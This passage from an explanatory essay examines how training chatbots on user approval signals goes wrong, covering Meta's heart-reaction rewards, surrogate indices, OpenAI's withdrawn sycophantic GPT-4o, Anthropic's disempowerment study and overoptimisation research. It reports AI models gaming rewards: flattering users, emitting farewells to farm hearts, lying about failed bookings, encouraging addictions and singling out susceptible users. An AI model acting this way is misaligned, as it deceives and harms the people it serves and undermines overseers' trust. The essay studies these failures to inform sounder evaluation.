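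This happened because people often give a heart as they leave, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In those conversations the farewell came after something had gone well, but the policy learned to produce the farewell without the good interaction before it.

Both models trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one comparison, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline reply offers to listen and ends by asking what is on the user's mind. The higher-scoring reply also offers to listen, then adds that tough times pass and lists places to get help. Some users would want the list, but a user who needed to talk would miss the question inviting them to, and P[Love] cannot measure that loss.

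Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high, reasoning that a helpfulness model would penalize a goodbye anywhere except at the end of a chat. They did not test this. Instead, they tried several weights for the heart reward and treated the farewells as a limit on how high the weight could go.

### When an early signal can stand in for a later one

The retention figures were meant to show that hearts are more than a momentary reaction. Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a later outcome a surrogate. They have studied surrogates for decades, mostly in medicine, where a trial may measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. A surrogate can correlate with the later outcome and still be a poor substitute for it.

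Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out the conditions for combining several early measurements into one prediction. They assume two datasets. The first is an experiment in which some people receive a change, such as a training programme or a new chatbot. It records early signals but ends before the later outcome. The second dataset contains early signals and later outcomes for other people, with no record of who received the change. From the second dataset, researchers estimate

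index = average later outcome of people with these early signals and this background

and then apply it to everyone in the experiment:

estimated effect = average index with the change − average index without it

The estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions.

- *Unconfoundedness*: within the experiment, who received the change was random, or as good as random once background is taken into account.
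- *Surrogacy*: for people with the same signals and background, knowing who received the change says nothing more about the later outcome.
- *Comparability*: people with the same signals and background have the same distribution of later outcomes in both datasets.

Surrogacy requires that the change affect the outcome only through the measured signals and that nothing unmeasured influence both the signals and the outcome. The two datasets cannot reveal a violation, because neither contains both the change and the later outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) starts from the same three assumptions and looks for a method that works when unmeasured influences are present.

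The method can work well. Athey and colleagues tested it on nine years of records from a 1980s Californian job programme for welfare recipients. They treated one site, Riverside, as the experiment and hid its later results. They used three other sites to estimate the link between early and later employment. The programme actually raised average employment over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first quarter's data predicted a rise of only 1.1 points, but one built from six quarters predicted 6.1. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the programme's early benefits faded.

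They knew that six quarters were enough because they could compare each prediction with what actually happened. For programmes without nine years of data, they propose a library of surrogates that have already passed such tests. It probably also helped that early employment is part of what they were trying to predict, whereas a heart reaction is not part of how someone fares a month later.

### A worked example

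Suppose a company surveys chatbot users a month after a conversation. Of those who gave a heart, 70% are satisfied with how things turned out, compared with 50% of those who did not. With the chatbot's present tone, 10% of users give a heart. A warmer tone raises this to 20%. (These figures are invented, and real hearts are far rarer.)

The index is 70% for users who gave a heart and 50% for the others. Its average was 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52% before the new tone and is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54% with it. The company concludes that the new tone improves later satisfaction by 2 points.

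Suppose the warmer tone also makes the advice vaguer, which lowers later satisfaction by 5 points in both groups. The true figure is then 0.2 × 65 + 0.8 × 45 = 49%, a loss of 3 points. The company would still compute 54%, because it would see the same hearts as before.

| | Satisfied, with a heart | Satisfied, without a heart | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tone | 70% | 50% | 52% |
| New tone, as the index predicts | 70% | 50% | 54% |
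| New tone also lowers satisfaction by 5 points | 65% | 45% | 49% |
| New tone only attracts more hearts | 60% | 50% | 52% |

In the last row, the tone has no effect on anyone's later satisfaction. The users who already gave hearts did so because their lives were going well, and 70% of them are still satisfied. The additional hearts come from people who would be satisfied 50% of the time with either tone. The group that gives hearts is now half of each, so its satisfaction rate falls to 60%, while the overall rate does not change. The index can therefore mislead even when the tone has no harmful side effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) makes this point about influences that affect both short-term and long-term behaviour. It also notes that short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls, which statisticians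 call the *surrogate paradox*.

Comparability can also fail. The 70% and 50% satisfaction rates might come from users in one country, while the new tone launches in another where people give hearts out of politeness. If satisfaction there is 55% with a heart and 50% without, the predicted gain from doubling the hearts is half a point instead of 2.

A signal can change its meaning when the product around it changes. In ordinary web search, a long stay on a page usually indicates that the page was useful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, point out that when the search engine puts an AI summary above the results, the same long stay may mean that the summary failed and the user had to look elsewhere, or that a good summary made the user curious. An index fitted before the summaries appeared would count a long stay as a success in either case.

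### Applying the test to hearts and retention

Han and colleagues used the correlation with retention to choose a signal. They did not build a surrogate index or claim to satisfy its assumptions. The correlation is reasonable evidence for choosing between hearts and thumbs, but much weaker evidence that training for hearts benefits anyone later.

Hearts were not randomly assigned in the regression. A person who enjoys chatbots will probably give more hearts on the first day and be more likely to return in the second week, whatever the replies are like. The number of first-day prompts captures only part of this enthusiasm.

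Even if the correlation were entirely causal, it would predict very little. If the heart ratio is the share of replies that get a heart, the live test raised it from 0.1% to 0.128%. The regression then implies that the odds of returning rise by about 0.02%. Where 40% of users return, that is roughly one extra user in 20,000. But the new tone reaches everyone, including the great majority who never leave a heart, and a slightly larger negative direct effect on retention would turn the gain into a loss. The surrogacy assumption rules out such an effect, which is hard to believe when the signal is this rare.

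The goodbyes are a clear failure of comparability. Athey and colleagues describe a similar case in advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy, so clicks predict purchases. If the advertiser switches to clickbait, people still click, but no longer because they are interested in the product. Athey and colleagues recommend adding other signals, such as time spent on the seller's website, because a change that inflates one signal is less likely to inflate all of them. The helpfulness and safety rewards in Meta's training play a similar role, although neither measures a later outcome.

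Even a perfect surrogate for retention would not establish whether replies benefit users, because retention is itself a proxy for benefit. It can rise when replies fail, as when a student comes back because the last answer taught them nothing. Han and colleagues list retention and trust among the signals they would like to explore. Their live test results cover only hearts and the replies themselves, so it is not known whether retention changed along with the 28% gain.

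### How often early signals reverse

Online platforms have far more experience with this problem than chatbot developers. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants mostly thought that a change that improves a platform's metrics in the short run seldom worsens them in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants suspected that published work exaggerates reversals because they make better stories, but said that systematic public evidence is scarce.

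The exceptions are instructive, because several involve the quality of content:

- Facebook removed some of the quality rules from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, including rules against clickbait. After a month these users were more active on most measures. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group.
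- Bing deliberately made its search results worse. Users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

A chatbot whose replies become warmer and less informative looks more like these cases than like a change to a button's colour. The harm in those cases took months or years to appear, so a check on days 8 to 14 would miss it. According to the workshop, a change to content ranking on social media takes about a month to show even half of its long-run effect on daily use.

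Participants also found that the best early signal for an outcome is often an early measurement of the same outcome. To learn whether the new tone affects retention, Meta could compare how many users in each arm of its live test were still active in the second week. This comparison doesn't rely on a correlation between hearts and retention, and random assignment spreads enthusiastic users roughly evenly across the arms. Random assignment is also why the workshop preferred surrogates learned from past experiments to those learned from ordinary user records. In a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary records often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign.

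One participant described how optimising for a surrogate can make it stop predicting the long-term outcome. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that increased activity on day 7 also increased it on day 60. A team told to raise activity on day 7 can send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 then rises, but the increase no longer predicts an increase on day 60. The farewells at Meta AI are the same kind of shortcut, found by a training algorithm instead of a team.

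### Learned proxies in recommender systems

Recommender systems have long had the same gap between quick signals and lasting value. Pan, Tang and colleagues write in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (2024) that clicks and engagement may not fully capture members' long-term satisfaction. Netflix has responded by learning from its own records which early behaviour tends to precede good long-term results.

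*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a recommender built on a language model. Separate reward models give a high value to viewing that encourages a member to return, explore more of the catalogue or stay engaged over time. The recommender trains on past events and learns more strongly from those with higher values, so a film that a member clicked on and abandoned counts for little.

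In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the new recommender improved the company's core metric by 0.006%, which is statistically significant at that scale. The test compared an entirely new system with the old one, so it does not show what the learned values contributed. Li and colleagues describe the quantity they aim to maximise as a proxy for satisfaction and retention.

The proxies may be safer at Netflix than in a chatbot. A recommender can only reorder existing titles, and the learned values apply to things that members watched. A language model composes new text, so it has many more ways to raise a score without providing what the score used to indicate.

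Even so, an early behaviour can look like a good or bad sign depending on how it is measured. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day a week, and looked for behaviour that preceded two weeks of regular use. Clicks appeared to be a good sign when the researchers ranked each day against the user's own history, but the association turned negative when they measured clicks per item shown, relative to the user's normal rate. Briefly browsing many categories changed sign in the same way, while saving items and exploring a topic in depth remained good signs under both measures. Online tests of rewards based on this screening showed gains in engagement and retention. Meta's odds ratios of 1.08 and 1.05 are close enough that different controls might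 well have reversed their order.

Developers who eventually observe the outcome can do better than a fixed proxy. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers to target. From the second month on, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Optimising directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a recommender that starts with early signals and corrects its estimates as the delayed results come in. In a test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, it did better than both relying on short-term proxies and waiting for the full result. Both methods require recording the long-term outcome for at least some people. Companies already record revenue, but recording a user's understanding or mood would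 require the kind of follow-up that only a few trials have attempted.

### Predicting whether chatbot users return

Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), a second group at Meta, have since examined how well a score computed before release can predict the behaviour of chatbot users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* divides the problem into three links. The label used in training has to represent the outcome the company cares about. The classifier has to respond to real differences between models, including models unlike those it learned from. The test prompts and the averaging of scores have to preserve the differences that appear among real users. Later links cannot repair a failure at an earlier one.

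Their classifier estimates whether a user will send a new prompt within six hours of a session's end. They averaged its scores over 4,832 fixed test cases for each model and compared the results with seven-day engagement in live experiments. They also used earlier experiments to fit a correction based on the classifier's score and three other facts known in advance, and then froze it. One was whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the model it would replace.

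Eight later experiments provided 113 comparisons between models. The raw classifier made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. The corrected score made 75, of which 58 were right and none were in the wrong direction. The live results for the remaining predictions were too uncertain to call. All 31 of the raw classifier's wrong predictions were among the 35 comparisons between models of different tiers. The correction brought no clear improvement in comparisons between models of the same tier.

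So a classifier trained on individual sessions to predict whether users return could rank whole models backwards. Han and colleagues' correlation of 0.95 doesn't conflict with this, because they used predicted hearts to forecast hearts, which are much more closely related than a return within six hours and a week's engagement. But this risk of reversal does make forecasting retention from hearts look riskier. Past experiments in which Meta had already measured the outcome made it possible to correct the forecast.

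Li and colleagues use the score to choose which models and system prompts (standing instructions to the model) to test live, and say it should not be used to decide launches. They state that engagement is not user welfare, and that a system tuned for engagement could reward needlessly long interactions. Their six-hour label is as ambiguous as any other return visit.

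## Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward signal based on these presses to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and released the updated model to everyone. Whereas training on heart reactions had made Meta AI say goodbye too often, the new GPT-4o flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

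### What went into the update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, its researchers tested many small changes to training separately, then combined them in a single model. They trained the model on examples of ideal replies, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The signals covered whether a reply was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users liked it.

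The April update combined several changes, including changes to user feedback such as the thumbs signal, to ChatGPT's memory of its users and to the freshness of the training data. OpenAI says the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not explain what that signal consists of.

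### What the tests found

| Test before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B tests | A small number of users: their thumbs, their choices between two replies and how much they used ChatGPT | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking to the model | Some thought it felt slightly off |

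None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

The A/B tests could not fill this gap because they largely measured approval. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is good.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes these tests more fully. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. The company had narrowed many candidates down to a handful, and the one that did best with users was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. So a developer who checked thumbs ratings against short-term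 retention would have found that the two agreed.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review.

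They agree that OpenAI released the update because test results were good and users were satisfied, despite the unease of some expert testers. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

### Withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked about opening a café that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

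It is unclear why the public disliked a model that the test users had liked. A test that averages many people's reactions can hide strong dislike among a few, and the complaints came from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. Flattery may also please people at first and annoy them later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the week of the withdrawal, hints at this by saying that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

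The restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding.

### How much is known about the cause

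OpenAI has confirmed that it added the thumbs signal, that the resulting model was sycophantic and that its tests did not catch this. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined what went into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, which would be the direct way to separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

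OpenAI's explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of the signals, and the primary signal puts a candid reply 1 point ahead of a flattering one. The thumbs signal favours flattery and cuts this lead by 0.6. A change to memory gives the model personal details to flatter people with, which cuts the lead by another 0.6. The policy starts at even odds, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1. (All these figures are invented.)

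| Changes included | Candid reply's lead | How often the policy flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0.005% |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| Memory only | 0.4 | 1.8% |
| Both | −0.2 | 88% |

A team that tested each change separately would see flattery in fewer than 2% of replies and could reasonably approve both. The primary signal is the same in every row, but it no longer determines which reply wins when both changes are made.

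The thumbs signal is unlikely to explain all of GG's sycophancy, because GG was apparently sycophantic before OpenAI added it. Earlier versions may still have learned from thumbs ratings in some other way, since OpenAI described them in its first statement as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models.

### OpenAI's search for a longer-term measure

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, it also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness in the real world, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment.

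In its August statement, OpenAI says that its goal is not to hold people's attention, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. If the four employees are right, HH is a counterexample, because people in OpenAI's own tests returned to it more often, and the company withdrew it a few days after releasing it.

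Return visits also matter to OpenAI as a business. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees in a message that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the message linked to a memo of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

OpenAI has since published several ways of measuring what its models do for people:

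- OpenAI's *LifeVal* is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well AI helps with everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork.
- OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a benchmark for replies in realistic conversations about mental health, developed with more than 80 licensed experts.
- OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) suggests that businesses judge AI by the work it accomplishes instead of by the number of active users.
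- The Signals programme, also from OpenAI, regularly publishes data on who uses ChatGPT and for what.

None of these is a measure of whether ChatGPT's users were better off some time after a conversation. The Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite comes closest, but it covers only learners. According to Digital Today, a South Korean news site, it tracks persistence, motivation, creative problem-solving and changes in cognitive ability over time. OpenAI plans to offer it to schools and universities after large validation studies.

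### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

The GPT-4o episode suggests that users reward flattery, but OpenAI published no figures on which replies got a thumbs-up. Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at this more directly in *Who's in Charge?*, using ratings of Claude. They studied *disempowerment*, which they define as a conversation making people's beliefs less accurate, leading them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leading them to act against their values.

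Because transcripts seldom reveal what people value or do next, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. They took about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of potential in these conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

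For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, endorsing a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe. For actions, a user asking whether to send a message now counts as mild, and a user handing over decisions in many areas of life counts as severe.

The researchers also looked for signs in the text that the harm had occurred. Some users had acted on a false belief, and others sent a message that Claude drafted and then wrote that they regretted it.

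| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Moderate or severe potential of at least one type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% in software development. Replies that distorted beliefs most often did so by sycophantically agreeing with something the user already thought, and outright invention was rare. Anthropic's study of personal guidance conversations similarly found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models.

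The figures for actual harm are probably too low. People who regret sending a message have little reason to return to the same conversation and say so, and people who still hold a false belief don't know there is anything to report.

The figures for potential depend on the classifier, Claude Opus 4.5. It gave the same severity rating as a person in 74% of 50 conversations and came within one level in 96%. The scale has only four levels, so an error of one level is large, and the analysis of ratings depends on the line between mild and moderate.

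### How users rated these conversations

Claude also has thumbs buttons, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer than unrated ones. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-ups, and the thumbs-up rate was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three types.

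The pattern changed when the text contained signs of actual harm. Conversations in which people seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that were not their own received far fewer thumbs-ups than the baseline. Conversations in which people adopted false beliefs still received more. Anthropic says a core part of the problem is the gap between how people see these exchanges at the time and how they experience them afterwards.

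Some of this contrast comes from how the researchers detected harm. They recognised many regretted actions by remarks such as "it wasn't me", and people who write that are already unhappy. They recognised adopted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from satisfied users. The researchers also found no confirmed examples with which to check their classifier for value judgements.

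The higher ratings for potential harm do not have this problem, but timing may explain part of them. Thumbs-ups rose from about 74% of ratings in the last three months of 2024 to about 83% between June and October 2025. Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common, especially after May 2025, so the rated ones are more likely to come from months when ratings were higher overall. If they all came from June to October 2025, their thumbs-up rate would be about 3 points above the overall baseline even if users had no preference for them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, but they compared each group with a single baseline for the whole period.

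Few users give ratings, and those who do may differ from other users or rate mainly replies that are unusually good or bad. In this analysis, the rating applied to the whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. For example, people who ask for a verdict on their partner may give a thumbs-up because the answer was clear, and they might have liked a clear but cautious answer just as much.

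The result is good evidence that developers cannot rely on thumbs ratings to detect this kind of harm, though it does not establish that disempowerment causes approval. If users had noticed and disliked what was happening, they should have rated these conversations lower.

### Ratings compared with a trained reward model

Developers don't have to train on raw thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N selects more strongly for high reward. The share of disempowering replies changed little as N grew.

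In one of these conversations, an overwhelmed user has a report due, has not eaten and asks the assistant to decide what to do. One reply orders the user to stop, eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but says the user knows the situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14, a gap that implies the first would be preferred in about 73% of comparisons.

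The researchers' grader classed the first reply as disempowering, which is debatable. A tired and hungry person who asks for a decision about lunch may be well served by getting one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grader was noisy and sometimes classed replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "you know best". Some of the reward model's apparent indifference may therefore come from the grader counting harmless replies as harmful.

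If the reward model really does barely separate disempowering replies from careful ones, adding a thumbs signal is riskier. OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until other changes weakened it. A reward model that barely separates the two kinds of reply would do little to limit disempowering ones in the first place, so even a lightly weighted thumbs signal could determine which kind the policy learns.

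## What strong optimisation does to a flawed reward

OpenAI changed several things at once in its April 2025 update, so we cannot tell from it what training on users' approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their policy learned to encourage addictions, lie about failed bookings and single out the users most likely to reward it for such behaviour.

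### The experiment

The policy was Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. The same model also played the users, except in one setting that used GPT-4o mini. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the user model gave each one.

| Setting | The user's situation | What earned high ratings | What the policy learned |
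|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Struggles with gambling, theft, violence or the like, and wants to give in | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a flight, room, table or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, talk the user out of booking or carry on as if nothing had happened |
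| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Trying it, which the simulation made enjoyable | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round, the policy held a fresh set of short conversations. The researchers treated the top sixteenth by rating as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and discarded the rest. They then updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples and does not need preference comparisons. The updated policy held the next round of conversations, and training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

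Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid being noticed. Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training.

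### Singling out susceptible users

Realistically, not every user in therapy conversations would reward encouragement, so Williams and colleagues mixed two kinds of user. Susceptible users rated encouragement highly, and their background notes suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The others rated good advice highly, and their notes suggested that they were independent.

Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the smallest share reported, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Reducing their share did little to weaken the effect.

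This may be because the best policy under a KL penalty raises the probability of high-reward replies separately for each prompt. If the prompt reveals that a user is susceptible, the policy can change its reply to that user without losing the reward it earns for good advice to the other 98%. When susceptible users are rare, there are fewer examples to learn from, but the same reply still scores best.

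The policy learned to target susceptible users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, the only clue was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to target the susceptible users faster than before. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When the opening messages gave no clue, the policy had to tell the users apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

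### Tests and safeguards

Williams and colleagues tested the trained models on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. Even models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored about the same as the original model, and those trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference. The benchmarks contained no conversations like those in which the models had learned to misbehave.

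Adding safety data helped little. The researchers took as many as 75% of the training examples from public collections of harmless and harmful replies. In therapy conversations the policy remained nearly as harmful as before, but its benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem.

Filtering worked better, though unevenly. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples, but none was best in every setting.

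In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these nudges, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions described hiding errors as deception. In therapy talk and political questions, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that got through. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues make the related point that a reward from an AI judge carries over the judge's blind spots.

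The researchers also asked a trained policy to reason in writing before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### What simulated users cannot establish

The experiment assumes flawed feedback and tests the effect of training on it. The booking tool always failed, and in the action advice setting, a harmful choice led to a good experience and higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call parts of this unrealistic and say they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. They did not use real users because repeated deployment would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

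So we cannot infer from the 2% figure how many real people reward harmful replies, or whether a chatbot could recognise those people. The figure may also depend on how the researchers selected examples. Training kept the top 6.25% of conversations as positive examples. If the researchers ranked all users together, a susceptible 2% could supply nearly a third of those examples. Real thumbs feedback may also overrepresent strong reactions, but nobody knows whether it does so to the same degree. The researchers converted ratings into thumbs because the simulator could not imitate feedback as sparse as real thumbs.

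Anthropic's analysis of rated Claude conversations is better evidence than the experiment that real users sometimes approve of replies that could harm them. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to identify such users during training even when they are rare, and that this is easy to miss in an average over all users.

### Overoptimisation curves

In these settings the reward favoured harmful replies from the start. Overoptimisation is a more common problem and sets in later. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

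Tracking human opinion throughout training would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to judge 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the judgements. They then optimised against a proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold reward changed.

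The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting model. The gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

- best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a is roughly how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-N peaks at 1.25 points when d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 replies. At d = 5 the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

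Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy performed better at the start and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Replies that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean in gold reward, so this kind of noise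 halves the gain but never reverses it.

The gold reward stands in for a rater, so the curves show only how far a proxy can drift from raters' opinions. As Gao and colleagues point out, the curves don't measure the gap between those opinions and what raters actually want. They also don't measure the gap between opinions and later effects. When raters prefer the reply that teaches less, as in the student example, even an excellent proxy for their opinions is the wrong reward.

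### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so long answers were only part of the problem.

Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one by treating training as a choice among replies whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best of n random draws from such a curve exceeds the average by about √(2 log n) times its spread. Moving a policy by a KL divergence of K is roughly like choosing among e^K replies, but M comparisons can only provide information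 about the replies they include. The largest possible gain therefore grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

The KL divergence a developer allows should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Increasing M from a thousand to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

The researchers tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 95–99% of the variation in peak gold reward, although a plain logarithm sometimes fitted equally well. They found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer could not do, and they did not test human preferences or train a policy. The rule also assumes that any errors in the comparisons are random rather than systematic.

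### A true part and a spurious part

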